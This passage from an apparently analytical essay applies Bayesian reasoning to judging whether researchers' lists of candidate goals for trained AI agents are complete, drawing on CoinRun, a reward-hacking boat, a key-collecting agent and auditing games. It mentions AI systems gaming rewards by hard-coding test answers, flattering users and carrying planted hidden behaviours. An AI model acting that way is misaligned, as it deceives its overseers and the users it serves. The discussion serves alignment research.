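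In both examples, the low total probability of the evidence, which is the denominator in Bayes' rule, was a warning sign. Before the test, the researchers with two hypotheses would have given the agent's behaviour a probability of only 1.3 percent. A low total isn't alarming in itself, because any sufficiently detailed observation is improbable, including the exact sequence of an agent's jumps. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest that people typically look for a new hypothesis when the evidence was improbable under every listed hypothesis and they had thought it possible to see evidence that fitted those hypotheses better. The permeable wall is such a case, because the agent could have stopped at the wall or turned back.

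### Setting a likelihood for "something else"

The result depends heavily on the 0.5, and it isn't obvious where such a number could come from. Statisticians argued about this in a discussion published in 1962, which *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) reprints. Leonard Savage held that people can always complete a list of hypotheses by adding "something else", though the probability of the data given that entry will be particularly vague. G. A. Barnard replied by asking for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else", and answered, "We do not know." Dennis Lindley saw no great difficulty, because a posterior only compares the hypotheses that people have suggested so far. Barnard objected that two such posteriors might rest on different sets of suggestions, making them hard to compare.

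*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which weighs evidence on whether AI systems are conscious, has the same difficulty. It averages over a list of views about consciousness that it acknowledges is incomplete. It considers adding an "Unknown Theory X", but says it is unclear what probability to give this theory or what it would predict.

Wenmackers and Romeijn leave both numbers open. In one version of their method, they write the prior of the catch-all as a symbol τ and its likelihood as a symbol x, and carry both through the calculation. For the permeable wall, the posterior of "something else" is then

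τx / (τx + 0.013(1 − τ)).

This is useful because it shows what someone would have to believe to reach a given conclusion. With a reserve of 5 percent, "something else" becomes more likely than not once x exceeds about 0.25. If x is 0.5, a reserve of about 2.5 percent is enough.

One way to choose x is to spread the probability evenly over the outcomes that the researchers distinguish before the test. If they ask only whether the agent will keep going right, x is 0.5, as in the table. If they distinguish four outcomes, x is 0.25 and the reserve rises to about 0.50. With ten outcomes, the reserve rises to only 0.29. The answer depends on how finely they divide the possible outcomes, which is a fairly arbitrary choice.

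They could instead ask people who haven't seen the result to name more goals and predict what each would lead the agent to do. The average of those predictions would be a biased estimate of x, since goals that people can name on request may not resemble the goals that nobody thinks of, but it would at least reflect something about the agent and its surroundings.

*A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) deals with a proposed extension of the standard theory of particles. For each relevant piece of evidence, it adds the hypothesis that some other viable theory can explain that piece. The corresponding hypothesis for CoinRun would be that some unlisted goal explains why the agent passes through the wall. This hypothesis fits the observation by definition, so the hard part is judging how probable it was before the observation.

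A hypothesis that fits any observation is also dangerous. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023) warns that the broadest version of "aliens did it" can never fail to explain the data, so it gains support whenever natural explanations do badly, as they sometimes will by chance in a large enough set of observations. "Something else" would have the same unfair advantage if researchers gave it a likelihood of 0.5 for whatever the agent did. Its probabilities for all the possible outcomes can't add up to more than 1, so researchers should fix them before the test. They should also repeat the test to see whether the surprise was a fluke. The permeable wall result wasn't a fluke, since the agent went through the wall every time it got there.

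The size of the reserve is easier to reason about, and Dellsén's formula can be adapted to estimate it. Let p be the chance, before anyone searches for further candidates, that the list contains the agent's goal, and let s be the chance that a search would find the goal if it were missing. If p is 0.9 and s is 0.5, a search that finds nothing leaves a 5.3 percent chance that the goal is missing, close to the reserve in the example. Auditing games give a very rough estimate of s. The AI investigator in *AuditBench* succeeded 35.5 to 58 percent of the time, and if p is still 0.9, using those rates for s gives a reserve of about 4 to 7 percent. But p is a guess, and the behaviours planted in auditing games may be easier to find than accidental ones.

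In theory, no reserve is needed if the class of hypotheses already contains every reasonable one. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) starts from such a class and gives each hypothesis H a prior of 2^(−K(H)), where K(H) is the length of the shortest program that describes H. A "new" hypothesis then receives the prior it would have had all along. This determines what weight to give "move right" once someone has thought of it, but it doesn't help anyone think of it, and nobody can calculate K in general.

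When somebody names a new goal, its prior comes out of the reserve for "something else". Suppose the researchers decide that "move right" deserved 0.02 of the original 0.05 and has a likelihood of 0.95. If the remaining 0.03 has a likelihood of 0.2, the average likelihood for the original reserve is still 0.5, so the posteriors for the coin and the wall don't change. "Move right" now has a posterior of about 0.51, and the rest of the reserve has 0.16. Naming the goal helps the researchers predict what the agent will do. If the agent next starts to the right of a coin, "move right" implies that it will run away from the coin, which they couldn't have predicted from "something else".

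### Objections to the argument

The boat's designers expected it to race, but this was a prediction of the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't show that "hit the targets" was missing from their list of candidate goals in the way "move right" was in the example. If somebody had asked them what goals the agent might acquire, the game score would have been an obvious answer, because they had chosen it as the reward, and it counts the targets hit. Nobody is known to have asked, so we can't tell whether they would have listed "targets" separately from "points". An agent that pursued targets for their own sake might have been a surprise of both kinds, but we would need to test this agent further to find out whether it did, because its loop in the lagoon doesn't show that.

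A harder objection to answer is that a means can become an end, as seems to have happened with the keys. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes systems that pursue for its own sake whatever training happened to reward, such as writing expected test answers into a program or flattering the user. If training can produce such systems, each strategy that people fail to foresee may also be a goal that they fail to list. Someone who had never thought of cheating by writing the test answers into a program would probably not have listed doing so as a possible goal of the AI writing the program.

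This is correct, and it is why the conclusion is that the evidence is weak rather than absent. However, omitting a means from a list of goals is serious only if training might turn that means into an end. An exploit that raises reward can't show that this has happened, because a system that wants high reward would use it too. The key-collecting agent is better evidence because it kept collecting keys when it had no use for them. Matthew Barnett predicted this agent by starting from a known means and asking what would happen if it became plentiful. To guard against omissions, anyone can similarly ask of each known means whether a system might come to pursue it for its own sake. The catalogue of exploits is a good place to find means that people had overlooked.

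Exploits can also point to features that a learned objective may track. The hovering hand showed that its reward depended on how things looked from one camera, so "look right to the camera" is a natural candidate for the objective it learned. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* identifies candidates more systematically. It diagrams the causes linking an AI's actions to its influence after deployment, and from this diagram derives three families of motives, which it calls "central but non-exhaustive". An unforeseen exploit can reveal a cause missing from such a diagram, and so suggest another thing the AI might pursue.

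Exploits are a valuable source of new candidate goals, but the goals they suggest, such as "please the rater", may already have been on the list. Exploits are also a poor guide to some of the goals that matter most here, because they show only what the reward depends on. In CoinRun, the reward depended on touching the coin. Studying ways to exploit that rule would not have suggested the goal "move right", because direction mattered only through where the level designers had put the coin. To find goals like that, people have to look for what stayed the same across the training situations.

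According to the last objection, exploits do show people misjudging consequences, but this is just as damaging, because someone who can't foresee what a goal implies will reject the right hypothesis. Suppose the boat did pursue points. Its trainers give "score points" a prior of 0.8 and "nothing coherent" a prior of 0.2. They expect a point-seeking boat to race, so they give circling a likelihood of 0.01 if the boat seeks points and 0.1 if it has learned nothing coherent. When it circles, the probability of the correct hypothesis falls from 0.8 to about 0.29. If they had worked out how many points the boat could earn in the lagoon and set the first likelihood at 0.9, the probability would have risen to about 0.97.

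Stanford would probably have some sympathy with this objection. In a later passage that Magnus quotes, Stanford says the limit on scientific belief depends on our ability to consider the alternatives and also "to consider their empirical consequences". *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* likewise assesses any candidate motive by first working out which actions an AI with that motive would choose. The record of exploits is good evidence that people will often get this step wrong, so it bears on how well they can judge a list of goals, but not much on whether the list is complete.

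The two faults are easy to confuse in practice. If the boat's trainers had also reserved 5 percent for "something else", with a likelihood of 0.5, that entry would have risen to about 0.48 and become the leading hypothesis, even though the right goal was already on their list. A rise in the reserve can mean that a goal is missing or that researchers have misjudged what a listed goal implies. They can often find out which by writing a simple program that pursues the listed goal and running it through the same test. If a program written to reach the wall also runs through a permeable one, their likelihood for "wall" was wrong. If it stops at the permeable wall, they need to think of another goal.
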